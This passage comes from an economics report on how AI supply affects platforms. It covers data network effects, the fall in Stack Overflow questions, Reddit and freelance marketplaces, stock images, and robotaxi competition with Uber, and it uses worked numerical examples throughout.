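The lower limit depends on the model's assumption that consumers want ever higher quality. At k = 0.0005, a consumer who avoids the $1 fee spends $500 to make something worth $1,000, and the creator fails because 100 fees can't pay for the quality consumers want. Few people who need a picture for a slide would behave like that. If quality beyond a certain point is useless to them, they leave when making an adequate picture costs less than the fee, which could happen long before the model's lower limit.

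Ali and colleagues also test several of their assumptions:

- The relevant cost includes human effort as well as running the AI. Even free AI might not remove the creator if using it well still takes hours.
- If serving each customer costs an extra 10 percent of the cost of making the work, 100 consumers protect the creator only as much as 10 did before. Work that needs adapting for every customer is therefore much more exposed.
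- A single supplier of the technology may hold its price down to keep the creator out, since it can then sell to every consumer separately.
- If the fee rises in proportion to quality, the cost of production no longer affects whether the creator survives. Given enough consumers, it always does.
- For some cost curves, where quality becomes harder to improve at an exponential rate, a creator with enough consumers survives however cheap the technology gets.

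The main result depends heavily on the fixed fee, so a platform may keep its creators longer if it lets them set their own prices than if it pays them all the same amount per view.

### What AI supply does not replace

Buyers may value a platform for reasons unrelated to its number of suppliers. In the central example, the premium disappears once AI supply is worth $9. But if the larger platform's user reviews are worth $3 to a buyer and the rival's are worth $1, a $2 premium remains.

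Links among users on the same side are often the most durable of these advantages. Belleflamme and Peitz argue that Amazon's main strength against its rivals comes from buyers' reviews and the recommendations it derives from their behaviour, and that Facebook's comes from connections between friends. AI can summarise product reviews, but it still needs reviews from people who have bought the product. It can also write amusing posts, but it can't replace friends as the source of news about their own lives.

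Reputation and liability may matter more when AI does the work. A human supplier with ten years of good reviews risks that reputation by doing bad work, while the operator of a bad AI supplier can relaunch it under a new name at almost no cost. In a webinar summarised by MIT Sloan Executive Education, Pierre Azoulay asks how a platform should verify the identity of AI agents, how they can earn a reputation, and who is responsible when a transaction fails. A platform that compensates buyers for failures can charge for that, as an insurer does. It needs enough money to pay the claims, but it doesn't need to be the largest platform.

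Payment networks are also hard to replace, even with AI, because a card is useless in a shop that doesn't accept it. Multi-homing, or using more than one network, weakens them. Rochet and Tirole point out that a shop can more easily refuse American Express, which charges it more, if most American Express cardholders also carry a Visa card.

Local density protects platforms for physical services. AI can explain how to fix a boiler, but a household with no heating needs someone nearby with the parts. Even driverless cars have to be near their passengers.

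Habit keeps existing customers on a platform until another offers enough to make switching worthwhile, but it does little to attract new ones. Habit may also weaken if people let an AI agent shop for them, since the agent can check every platform each time.

### When data from users brings the advantage back

Many economists expect AI to strengthen large platforms. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI improves with data and use, which favours companies that already have the most of both. Better AI then attracts more users, who produce more data. This data network effect could replace the advantage that a platform loses when AI replaces its suppliers.

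*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) turns the loop into a simple rule:

change in useful data = e × use − d × existing data

A company's stock of useful data settles at e × use / d, where e is the amount of useful data that each request adds, use is the number of requests per month, and d is the share of the stock that goes out of date each month. With one useful record per request and 10 percent going out of date each month, a company that handles 10 million requests a month has 100 million useful records, and a rival with a tenth of the use has 10 million. If the rival then grows to have as many users as the leader, the gap in data halves in about seven months. If half of the data went out of date each month, the gap would halve in one month.

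The paper finds that several companies can coexist if the strength of this loop is below a threshold, but one takes the whole market if it is above. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) similarly concludes that with strong enough data effects, a small early lead can grow until one company dominates. Both results are theoretical, and neither establishes that a real market has passed the threshold.

How much each extra record improves the product matters as much as how many records a company has. Suppose the leader's data makes its product worth $4 a month more to a user. If value rises in proportion to the amount of data, a rival with a tenth as much data adds 40 cents, and the leader's advantage is $3.60. If the first records bring most of the improvement, the rival's data might add $3.50, which leaves the leader an advantage of 50 cents.

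In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright use smart thermostats as an example of early learning. A smart thermostat needs little data to learn when its owner wants the heating on, so Nest, which made the first one, soon faced strong competitors. Self-driving cars are at the other extreme. They can reach 90 percent accuracy after a moderate amount of driving, but they are worth little until they can also handle rare events such as dust storms, which takes far more driving to learn.

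For data to protect a company, customers must also care about the improvement the data bring. Most people choose a television for its picture rather than its recommendations, whereas recommendations are central to TikTok. Rivals must also be unable to copy the improvement or learn it from other data. Speech recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, and the leading one got better the longer a person used it. After researchers trained systems on existing collections of speech, many companies could offer new users a good service.

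Some data improves a product only for the person it came from. A music service that learns one listener's taste becomes harder for that listener to leave, but it is no better for a newcomer. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. In across-user learning, one person's use improves the product for everyone, which helps a company win new customers. A company is best protected when it has both. In Hagiu and Wright's formal model, presented in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), customers' beliefs about which company will win also affect the outcome.

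Hagiu and Wright's companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, concludes that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less. One likely reason is that a user can judge an AI product by how good it is now, whereas joining a new social network is pointless unless friends join too. Azoulay also thinks companies mostly overstate the protection their data give them. He makes exceptions for data that arise continuously from use of one platform, data that a company in a regulated industry can legally keep to itself, and data that take special expertise to collect and clean.

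AI is likely to weaken a platform when general models, trained on data anyone can obtain, do the suppliers' work well enough. It is likely to strengthen a platform whose users keep producing data that rivals can't get, if that data stays useful and improves the product for new customers as well as existing ones.

A platform can lose the advantage its suppliers gave it and then gain a new one from its buyers' data. In the central example, AI supply worth $9 eliminates the premium that the larger platform could charge because of its 1,000 suppliers. If data from its buyers then raise the value of its own AI to $11 while the rival's stays at $9, the larger platform can again charge $2 more. It would then need to keep its buyers but not its suppliers.

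## Question sites and creative marketplaces when AI does the contributors' work

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, received more than 200,000 new questions in March 2014 and fewer than 1,000 in September 2026. AI now answers many of the questions its volunteers used to answer. Marketplaces for freelance work and stock images have changed in the same way, but less. Their contributors were paid, so it is easier to see who lost money.

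### How far Stack Overflow has fallen

The table uses yearly question totals from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, as given in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The Data Explorer gives public access to the site's database, so anyone can count the questions.

| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 | 182,000 |
| 2019 | 1,756,000 | 146,000 |
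| 2020 | 1,855,000 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,300 | 1,800 |

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) later used the same database and counted 969 questions in September 2026. Figures for recent months depend on when someone runs the query. The two articles give 1,076 and 1,705 for June 2026, so small monthly changes mean little. The database also leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete older questions, so the true decline is probably steeper than the counts show.

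The decline began well before AI chatbots. The monthly count had already dropped from 207,000 to 109,000 by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and beginners often got rude replies. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts from new users, which found that 49 percent were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

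The number of questions was already falling by about 15 percent a year from 2020 to 2022. If it had kept falling at that rate, the site would have received roughly 820,000 questions in 2025. It received 109,000, or 87 percent fewer. That rate probably overstates the earlier decline, because the pandemic had pushed up the count in 2020.

Some of that gap may not be due to AI. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points out that Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 over its policy on AI-written content, and that the policy then changed. Both could have driven people away.

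### What ChatGPT caused

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with other question sites that ChatGPT affected less, including Russian and Chinese ones whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Posting on Stack Overflow fell 25 percent relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, and the researchers attributed that difference to ChatGPT. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most.

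Xue and colleagues (2026) made comparisons within Stack Overflow and estimated an average decline of 14 percent, growing to 28 percent over time. An earlier version of their study reported only 2.6 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, collect these estimates and criticise the designs. For example, when a study compares Stack Overflow with other websites, anything that happened only at Stack Overflow is counted as an effect of ChatGPT. The site banned AI-written answers five days after ChatGPT's release, and that ban alone might have discouraged some users. The strike is less of a problem for the 25 percent estimate, because it began just after the six months ended.

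An early loss of 14 to 25 percent is therefore plausible, but it is far smaller than the 87 percent gap in 2025. AI tools became much better and more popular in the meantime, so they are the most likely cause of most of the later decline. No comparison group confirms this, but the kinds of questions that disappeared support this explanation.

### How the losses can feed on themselves

Easy questions were the first to disappear. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python, a popular programming language. Before ChatGPT, about 33 percent were basic and 15 percent were advanced. Three years later, basic questions had fallen to 7 percent and advanced ones had risen to 54 percent. The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects with many existing posts, where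 AI models had the most material to learn from.

These are shares of a shrinking total. If they held for the whole site, the number of basic questions fell by about 99 percent between November 2022 and December 2025, and the number of advanced questions fell by almost 90 percent.

The usual account is that experts then have fewer people to help and fewer chances to earn reputation, so they answer less. The remaining users get worse or slower answers, and more of them leave, which gives the remaining experts even less reason to stay.

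Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, tested parts of this account with data from one year before ChatGPT's release to one year after. They classed users as producers if they made at least ten posts in the first year and at least 80 percent of those posts were answers. Producers posted about 3.8 answers each at the start of the period. That number dropped by about 0.2 at ChatGPT's release and then declined faster than before, which supports the part of the account in which experts withdraw.

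The evidence on whether answers got worse is mixed. When ChatGPT was released, the share of producers' answers that askers accepted rose by about 2 percentage points, while the share for consumers fell by 2 points. Consumers' answers had also become more similar to ChatGPT's, so some consumers may have been pasting in AI answers that contained mistakes. But the experts who stayed did as well as before or better.

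Kim and colleagues also report that the average number of answers per contributing consumer rose. This is partly because the number of consumers who posted any answers fell from 7,308 to 3,413, and those who stopped had posted relatively few. Consumers who answered in both years posted almost exactly as many as before.

### Experts, novices and peers

Heydari (2026), in *The Direction of Value Flow*, offers a theory of why some sites collapse while similar ones survive. On some sites, most of the value flows from experts to novices, while on others people of similar skill help or entertain each other. In the theory, the more a site depends on the flow from experts to novices, the less capable AI has to be for the site to collapse.

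A simplified example shows why. Suppose an expert gets up to $1 a month of satisfaction and reputation from a site, and taking part costs the expert 60 cents' worth of time. A share d of the benefit comes from helping novices and the rest from talking with other experts. If AI draws away a fraction r of the novices, the expert's benefit is

1 − d × r

and the expert leaves when this falls below 60 cents.

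| Share of benefit from helping novices | Novices AI can draw away before experts leave |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 40% or less | all of them |

A site can also collapse because people temporarily expect too much of AI. Suppose d is 80 percent and AI can really satisfy 40 percent of the novices. Experts would get 68 cents and stay. But if 60 percent of the novices believe that AI can replace the site, experts get 52 cents and leave, and the other novices then have no reason to stay.

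Correcting the mistake does not revive the site, because an expert who returns alone finds nobody to help and nobody to talk to. If the same proportion of interested novices returned with the experts, about 88 percent of the experts would have to come back at once for returning to be worthwhile. In Heydari's own model, the whole surviving group has to return together.

The theory also predicts that if a site loses its novices but survives, the remaining experts will get a larger share of their benefit from each other. There are hints of this on Stack Overflow. Kim and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, 3.3 percent of producers' questions were about entirely new topics, compared with 1.9 percent of consumers' questions. Responding to reports of its decline, the company says developers now ask more advanced questions and use the site to check AI answers (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack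 Overflow*, 2026).

A simpler explanation is that AI is very good at programming questions, whether experts are helping novices or peers are helping each other. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study a site where experts help novices with a subject AI handles badly, or one where peers help each other with a subject it handles well. Reddit allows something close to that test.

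### When a useful AI service leaves users worse off

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey slower, because each driver picks the fastest route without considering the delay it causes others. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) builds a similar model of an AI service and a forum. The AI's answers are excellent just after training but then go out of date. The forum is more useful when more people use it.

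In their example, the AI is worth A = 3 to a user in the round when it trains, and half as much after each further round without training. The forum is worth F, the fraction of users who are there, so it would be worth 1 if everyone used it. Everyone starts with the AI. In each later round, the share choosing the AI is

e^A / (e^A + e^F)

where A and F are the values from the round before. The table follows the example if the AI never trains again.

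| Round | Share using AI | Value of AI | Value of forum | Average value to users | Total so far | Total without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 12.2 | 20 |

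Users gain a lot at first, but by round 7 their total benefit is smaller than it would have been with the forum alone, and the gap keeps growing.

Much of this loss comes from the model's assumption that people sometimes pick the worse service. A third of them still use the AI when its answers are worthless, so the forum never regains its full value. If users were five times as sensitive to the difference in value, almost all of them would return to the forum, and their total over 20 rounds would be 19.6 instead of 12.2. At fifty times the original sensitivity, the total drops to 18.0, because the empty forum looks even worse and everyone stays with the declining AI for longer.

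The loss also depends on how often the AI company trains. In this example, the company earns the most by training seven times in 20 rounds, and users are then better off than without AI. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule harms users, but they do not estimate how common those cases are.

Real conditions look more favourable than the model's. The model has only one AI service, whereas in reality several companies compete and release new AI systems every few months, and these systems can look up current documentation. The model also treats a forum with no active users as worthless. Anyone can still read Stack Overflow's roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which become less useful as programming tools change, but much more slowly than the forum in the model does.

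### Private answers and the public archive

An answer on Stack Overflow also helps people who never asked the question, while the same answer in a private chat with an AI model helps only the person who asked. Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, models how private answers affect a public archive, and distinguishes a fall in the number of questions posted from a fall in the share answered.

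Suppose people post 1,000 new questions a month, and 800 contributors answer one each. A tenth of the archive goes out of date every month, so its size settles at ten times the monthly number of new answers.

| | Questions posted | Contributors | Share answered | New answers | Size of archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 800 | 8,000 |
| AI answers half the questions | 500 | 800 | 100% | 500 | 5,000 |
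| Contributors also leave | 500 | 300 | 60% | 300 | 3,000 |

In the second row, people who still post are more likely to get an answer, but the archive shrinks. In the third row, AI has made the contributors' own work more rewarding, so fewer of them spend time on the site. A fall in the number of questions can come from people asking AI instead, but if the share answered also falls, that is a sign that contributors are leaving.

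The remedies differ too. If people published 200 of the 500 solutions they got from AI each month, the archive would gain those 200 entries, but the 500 missing contributors would still need some other reason to return, such as more recognition or pay. Stack Overflow is trying a version of the first remedy with a service where AI agents can share and check solutions.

The size of the loss depends on which questions disappear. Sun assumes that routine questions add nothing lasting to the archive, and that AI takes a larger share of these than of questions with new answers. If all 500 missing questions were repeats, the archive would lose nothing. Their absence could even help, since contributors might prefer to work on more interesting problems. But Han and colleagues' figures imply that Stack Overflow has also lost most of its difficult questions, and some of those would have produced new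 knowledge.

A smaller archive could also hold back AI, which learned much of its programming from sites like this one. According to KIberblick, little new material of this kind now appears for recent programming tools. Models might make up for that by reading manuals and source code and by running programs to see what works. AI companies can also learn from customers' conversations where their terms allow it, but that knowledge stays with the company.

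### Why Reddit did not follow

Reddit is a discussion site divided into thousands of communities, some of which exist to give advice. Ibrahim and Zaki compared posts in 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law, medicine and computer problems, with posts in 90 hobby communities, where members mostly share photos and projects. They also compared posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with posts from the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release.

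Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones, with a margin of error that extends down to a 3.4 percent decline. To check whether AI-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones, the researchers ran an AI-text detector on 274,411 posts. The share of AI posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, too little to hide the 8 percent decline an earlier study of Reddit reported.

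They also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that different kinds of community were already diverging at rates as large as the effects in published studies. Communities for idle curiosity, such as one that explains things in simple terms, lost 18 percent of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had been shrinking by about that much every year.

This result fits poorly with Heydari's theory, since people who ask strangers about the law or their health are mostly novices looking for someone who knows more. Those communities may not have reached the point of collapse. The main comparison covers only the first six months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used it.

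AI search might even bring people to such sites. Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written summaries that appear above the search results and link to their sources. Google does not allow them to cite Reddit communities marked as unsuitable for work, though ordinary search results still list those communities. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) uses these communities as a comparison group for the rest of Reddit. It covers 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and measures what changed after August 15, 2024, when Google extended the summaries to six more countries.

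Daily comments rose by 12.0 percent and the number of commenters by 12.4 percent, relative to the comparison group. The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities based on opinion and personal experience as in those based on facts. A summary can be enough to learn the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may click through to the whole discussion.

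Most of the extra benefit to experience-based communities disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. The summaries had no clear effect on the number of new posts, so the visitors joined existing discussions more than they started new ones.

The comparison is imperfect because Google had already launched the summaries in the United States in May 2024, so the "before" period includes some of their effect. Anything else that changed the use of adult communities, such as new age checks, could also distort the result. Fact-based sites have done worse than Reddit. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia by about 15 percent and clicks from Google to other websites by 38 percent.

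### A site can lose its contributors and keep its business

Stack Overflow's owner no longer depends only on the public site. It sells companies a private version that organises their internal knowledge, and AI developers use its archive to train and improve their models. Contributors published their answers under a licence that lets others reuse them with credit, which makes it harder for the company to charge for the archive. The archive also loses commercial value if nobody adds to it.

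Reddit still has active contributors and earns most of its money by showing them advertisements. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $549 million from advertising in one quarter and $36 million from licensing its data. At those rates, licensing would replace little of the advertising revenue Reddit would lose if its contributors left.

Programmers who ask questions have probably gained so far. They get an answer from AI in seconds, often at no extra charge, and nobody closes their question as a duplicate. Stack Overflow was also free, so their gain is in time and convenience.

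### Freelance marketplaces

AI can replace the work that buyers pay for on freelance marketplaces. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for more manual work on a large freelance site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21 percent relative to the others. Image-generating AI reduced posts for image work by 17 percent.

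The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid more, much as the questions left on Stack Overflow were harder. Freelancers did not necessarily earn more in total, though, because more of them were competing for each job.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) tracked individual freelancers on Upwork, another large site. Those in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. A strong record did not protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost the most. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, regular answerers did better than others at getting their answers accepted.

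Neither study measures what buyers gained. A company that used to pay $100 for a product description and now gets one of the same quality from AI for a few cents saves nearly the whole $100. If the AI version were worth only $5 to the company, it could be better off hiring a good writer, but then it would presumably have kept doing so. The drop in advertisements therefore suggests that buyers preferred AI at its price, though some may have had less work to give out.

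Marketplaces can earn more even as their buyers leave. Fiverr, which sells freelance services at listed prices, had 4.3 million active buyers at the end of 2022 and 3.6 million two years later. Average yearly spending per buyer rose from $262 to $302, so total spending fell about 4 percent, from $1.13 billion to $1.09 billion. Fiverr's own revenue rose 16 percent over the same period, from $337 million to $392 million.

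Freelancers therefore probably received less while the marketplace took in more. Part of Fiverr's growth came from advertising, subscriptions and other services, some of which it sold to freelancers. Demand for online work also weakened after the pandemic, so AI was not the only reason buyers left. A marketplace cannot keep making up for lost buyers by charging the remaining users more, because those users can move to a rival or deal with each other directly.

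### Stock images

Image marketplaces can sell AI work alongside human work, so they can still make a sale when a buyer chooses AI. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Goldberg and Lam studied a large marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. Many more images went on sale and total purchases rose, which benefited the marketplace and its buyers. But many human sellers lost out, and the number of artists who did not use AI fell.

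Such sites mostly sell images through subscriptions or credits, at prices they set. Buyers can therefore gain from a wider choice without paying less per image.

The marketplace can also license its contributors' work to AI developers. Shutterstock earned about $104 million in 2023 from licensing its collection for AI training. It shares some of this money with the photographers and illustrators, but the site sets the payment terms, and a single contributor has little power to change them.

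Buyers of AI images have to describe what they want and may need many attempts to get it, which takes effort that human-made images mostly don't require. Luo and colleagues add this effort to their model of a marketplace that sells its own AI images. In their earlier example, without payment for training data, the AI image was worth $7 and sold for $7, and 40 percent of buyers chose it. If getting a good result takes $1 worth of effort, the marketplace has to cut the price to $6. The same buyers still choose AI, creators charge and sell as much as before, and the marketplace earns 40 cents less per buyer in the market.

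Easier prompting would therefore benefit the marketplace and not its customers, unless they had a good alternative elsewhere.

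## Ride-hailing when cars need no drivers

A passenger needs a car a few minutes away, whereas an image marketplace can deliver an AI picture from a data centre on another continent. Even when AI does the driving, somebody has to buy the cars and keep them near the riders. Uber, the largest ride-hailing company in the United States, leaves that to its drivers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver. Waymo provides more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities with about 4,000 cars, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). That is about 18 trips a day for each car.

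### What drivers bring besides driving

A driver brings a car as well as labour, and pays for its fuel, insurance and repairs. Uber said it paid 8.8 million drivers and couriers $20.8 billion, including tips, in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*. That averages about $2,400 each for the three months, so many of them must work part-time.

Part-time drivers let the supply of cars grow at busy hours without Uber buying any. When fares rise on a Friday evening, more drivers log on, and when they go home, their cars cost Uber nothing. Hall (2026) reports in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* that this supply is highly elastic, meaning that a small rise in pay brings out many more drivers. Uber can also change drivers' pay through its commission. Cutting the commission from 25 to 15 percent raises the driver's share of a $20 fare from $15 to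 $17.

A fleet owner pays for its cars all day. Suppose a robotaxi costs $100 a day to own and $5 an hour to run, while a driver with a car costs $30 an hour and nothing when there is no work. For a car needed h hours a day, the robotaxi is cheaper if

100 + 5 × h < 30 × h

which means more than four hours.

| Hours needed per day | Cost of a robotaxi | Cost of a driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $60 |
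| 4 | $120 | $120 |
| 10 | $150 | $300 |
| 16 | $180 | $480 |

If a city needs 1,000 cars for 16 hours a day and another 1,000 for a two-hour peak, robotaxis alone cost $290,000 a day and drivers alone cost $540,000. The cheapest choice is 1,000 robotaxis all day and 1,000 drivers at the peak, for $240,000. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a market of this kind, where a fixed robotaxi fleet and a flexible pool of drivers serve uncertain demand.

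But drivers may not be willing to work only at the peak. Two hours at $30 an hour may not pay for a car, and drivers who have lost the rest of the day's work may find other jobs. The robotaxi would be cheaper even for the two-hour peak if drivers asked for $60 an hour, or if the cost of owning a robotaxi fell below $50 a day.

### How far away the nearest car is

Let ρ be the number of idle cars per square kilometre. If they are scattered at random, the chance that none is within r kilometres of a passenger is e^(−πρr²). Adding up that chance over all distances gives the expected distance to the nearest car:

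1 / (2 × √ρ)

With one idle car per square kilometre, the nearest is on average 0.5 km away in a straight line. With four it is 0.25 km away, and with 16 it is 0.125 km away. At 20 km an hour, the car takes 90, 45 or 23 seconds to arrive, though real streets add to these times. On these figures, a company with a quarter as many idle cars as its rival keeps passengers waiting 45 seconds longer if the rival has four per square kilometre, but only 23 seconds longer if the rival has 16.

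Uber's network is dense because drivers and riders attract each other, which is the cross-side effect at the centre of two-sided market theory. A company that owns driverless cars can get the same density by buying enough of them. Size is still an advantage, but it becomes an economy of scale, available to any company with enough money.

The table uses Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). Most of the estimates are minimums. The last column assumes that a third of the cars are idle.

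| City | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² | Distance to nearest idle car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 900 | 310 | 2.9 | 0.5 km |
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 860 | 1.4 | 0.7 km |
| Austin | 300 | 390 | 0.8 | 1.0 km |
| Atlanta | 200 | 260 | 0.8 | 1.0 km |
| Phoenix | 500 | 900 | 0.6 | 1.2 km |

Waymo would need about 2,100 more cars to cover Phoenix as densely as Los Angeles. At an assumed $100,000 each, they would cost $210 million, a little over 1 percent of the $16 billion that, according to Quartz, Waymo raised in early 2026.

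The extra cars would also need passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data that Waymo has to report to California's regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in the state drove 18 percent more miles than in the second quarter but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, although Waymo may have been using some cars to prepare for new areas.

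When one company owns the cars, it is also harder for rivals to share the benefit of having many of them nearby. Drivers typically use several apps, as Hall notes, so one idle driver shortens the wait on both Uber and a smaller competitor, while an idle Waymo car shortens it only on the apps where Waymo offers the car. Size could therefore matter more with robotaxis than it did with human drivers.

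### When a platform with drivers survives

In *Evolution of Ride Services*, accepted by *Management Science*, Noh, Tunca and Xu model competition between a ride-hailing platform and a company that owns its robotaxis. In many of the larger markets they consider, the platform has more customers, higher profits and shorter waits, even if its costs are higher, but it also charges more. According to *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, an earlier version found that the platform often wins when customers are willing to wait.

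University of Maryland's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) gives the researchers' two main reasons for Uber's advantage. A platform can quickly change its supply of drivers by adjusting its commission, and it has no money tied up in cars. The first reason matters most when demand has sharp peaks. In the earlier example, using a driver instead of a robotaxi for the two-hour peak saved $50 a day per car.

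Having to buy its cars puts a robotaxi company at a disadvantage in a price war. Suppose a ride costs $20, of which the platform keeps $5. The robotaxi company spends $5 running the car and needs $10 to recover the purchase price, so it also makes $5. If fares fall to $14, the platform still earns $3.50 at the same commission rate, while the robotaxi company loses $1 a ride. The researchers mention General Motors, which closed its robotaxi business, Cruise, after heavy spending and trouble with regulators.

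However, a fleet owner that has already paid for its cars can also be harder to drive out of the market, because it is better off running them at any fare above $5 than leaving them parked. The platform's drivers get only $10.50 of a $14 fare, and they can leave if their share no longer covers their time and cars.

Tunca says the platform's advantage will last unless robotaxi fares fall to about half of ride-hailing fares, which he thinks is unlikely within five to ten years (WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026)). The financial data company S&P Global forecasts that robotaxis will eventually be more than 60 percent cheaper than human-driven rides, according to Quartz. Human-driven rides now cost a median of $3.25 a mile, so robotaxis would cost less than $1.30. The two forecasts may be compatible, because S&P expects robotaxis to provide only about 10 percent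 of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and to draw level with human drivers around 2041.

Noh and colleagues also find that waits can get longer when a robotaxi company enters the market. Lower fares attract more passengers, and the total number of cars may fall if more drivers leave than robotaxis are added. A passenger who saves $2 on the fare but waits six minutes longer is worse off if each minute is worth 50 cents to them. When customers are impatient and the robotaxi company has high costs, its entry can leave society worse off.

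### Mixed fleets and the passengers they miss

A platform with both robotaxis and drivers has to choose which to send to each passenger. Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin simulated that choice using 1.1 million trips taken in New York between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the platform prefers to send robotaxis because it has already paid for them. Drivers then earn less, and some leave before there are enough robotaxis to replace them.

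When 9,000 robotaxis replaced all 13,000 drivers, the share of people who requested a ride and got one fell from 93 percent to 84 percent. Each robotaxi served about 30 percent more passengers than a driver had, so the drop came from the smaller fleet and the platform's decision to keep its cars in the busiest areas. Service fell by about 5 percent in Times Square and by 13 percent in Stapleton, a neighbourhood on Staten Island.

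Waits rose by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some suburbs. The simulated passengers give up after 20 minutes, so those suburbs probably had almost no service. The simulation covers only the middle of the day. A fixed fleet might do worse during the evening rush and better late at night, when few people want to drive.

A platform can avoid some of this by giving drivers more of the good trips during the changeover. It would earn less from its robotaxis at first but keep the drivers it still needs.

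### Waymo's own app and Uber's

Waymo sells most of its rides through its own app. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can get a Waymo car only through Uber, which may send a human driver instead. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called that "a little bit of a crapshoot" and said Waymo wanted its own relationship with riders. It had worked with Uber early on because it lacked scale.

Waymo and Uber are now moving apart. Waymo cars left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year trial (Popa, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*, 2026). Waymo has also told Uber that it will launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber will then be free to offer other companies' robotaxis there (Popa, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*, 2026). At first, Waymo plans to keep its cars on Uber's app too (Begeek, *Waymo veut prendre ses distances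 avec Uber*, 2026). But the contract should expire in May 2028, and Waymo is considering leaving altogether (Huang, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, 2026).

Waymo gave about 250,000 rides a week in May 2025 and about twice that in early November 2026. The company expected to pass a million a week by the end of the year. Most of the rides are in California, where Waymo gave 1.53 million in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier.

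The research firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis account for 15 percent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix (cited in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Their share of rides is probably smaller because Waymo charges more per ride. If its fares are 35 percent higher, 15 percent of spending is about 12 percent of rides.

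A single decision can affect a whole fleet of robotaxis. In November 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving across the United States after California banned it in the state, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). During an earlier freeway pause, Waymo's California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to 288,000 in July and August, though Hubbard cannot tell how much of the drop was due to the pause. Uber's drivers could still use the freeways both times.

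### What the fares say about passengers' gains

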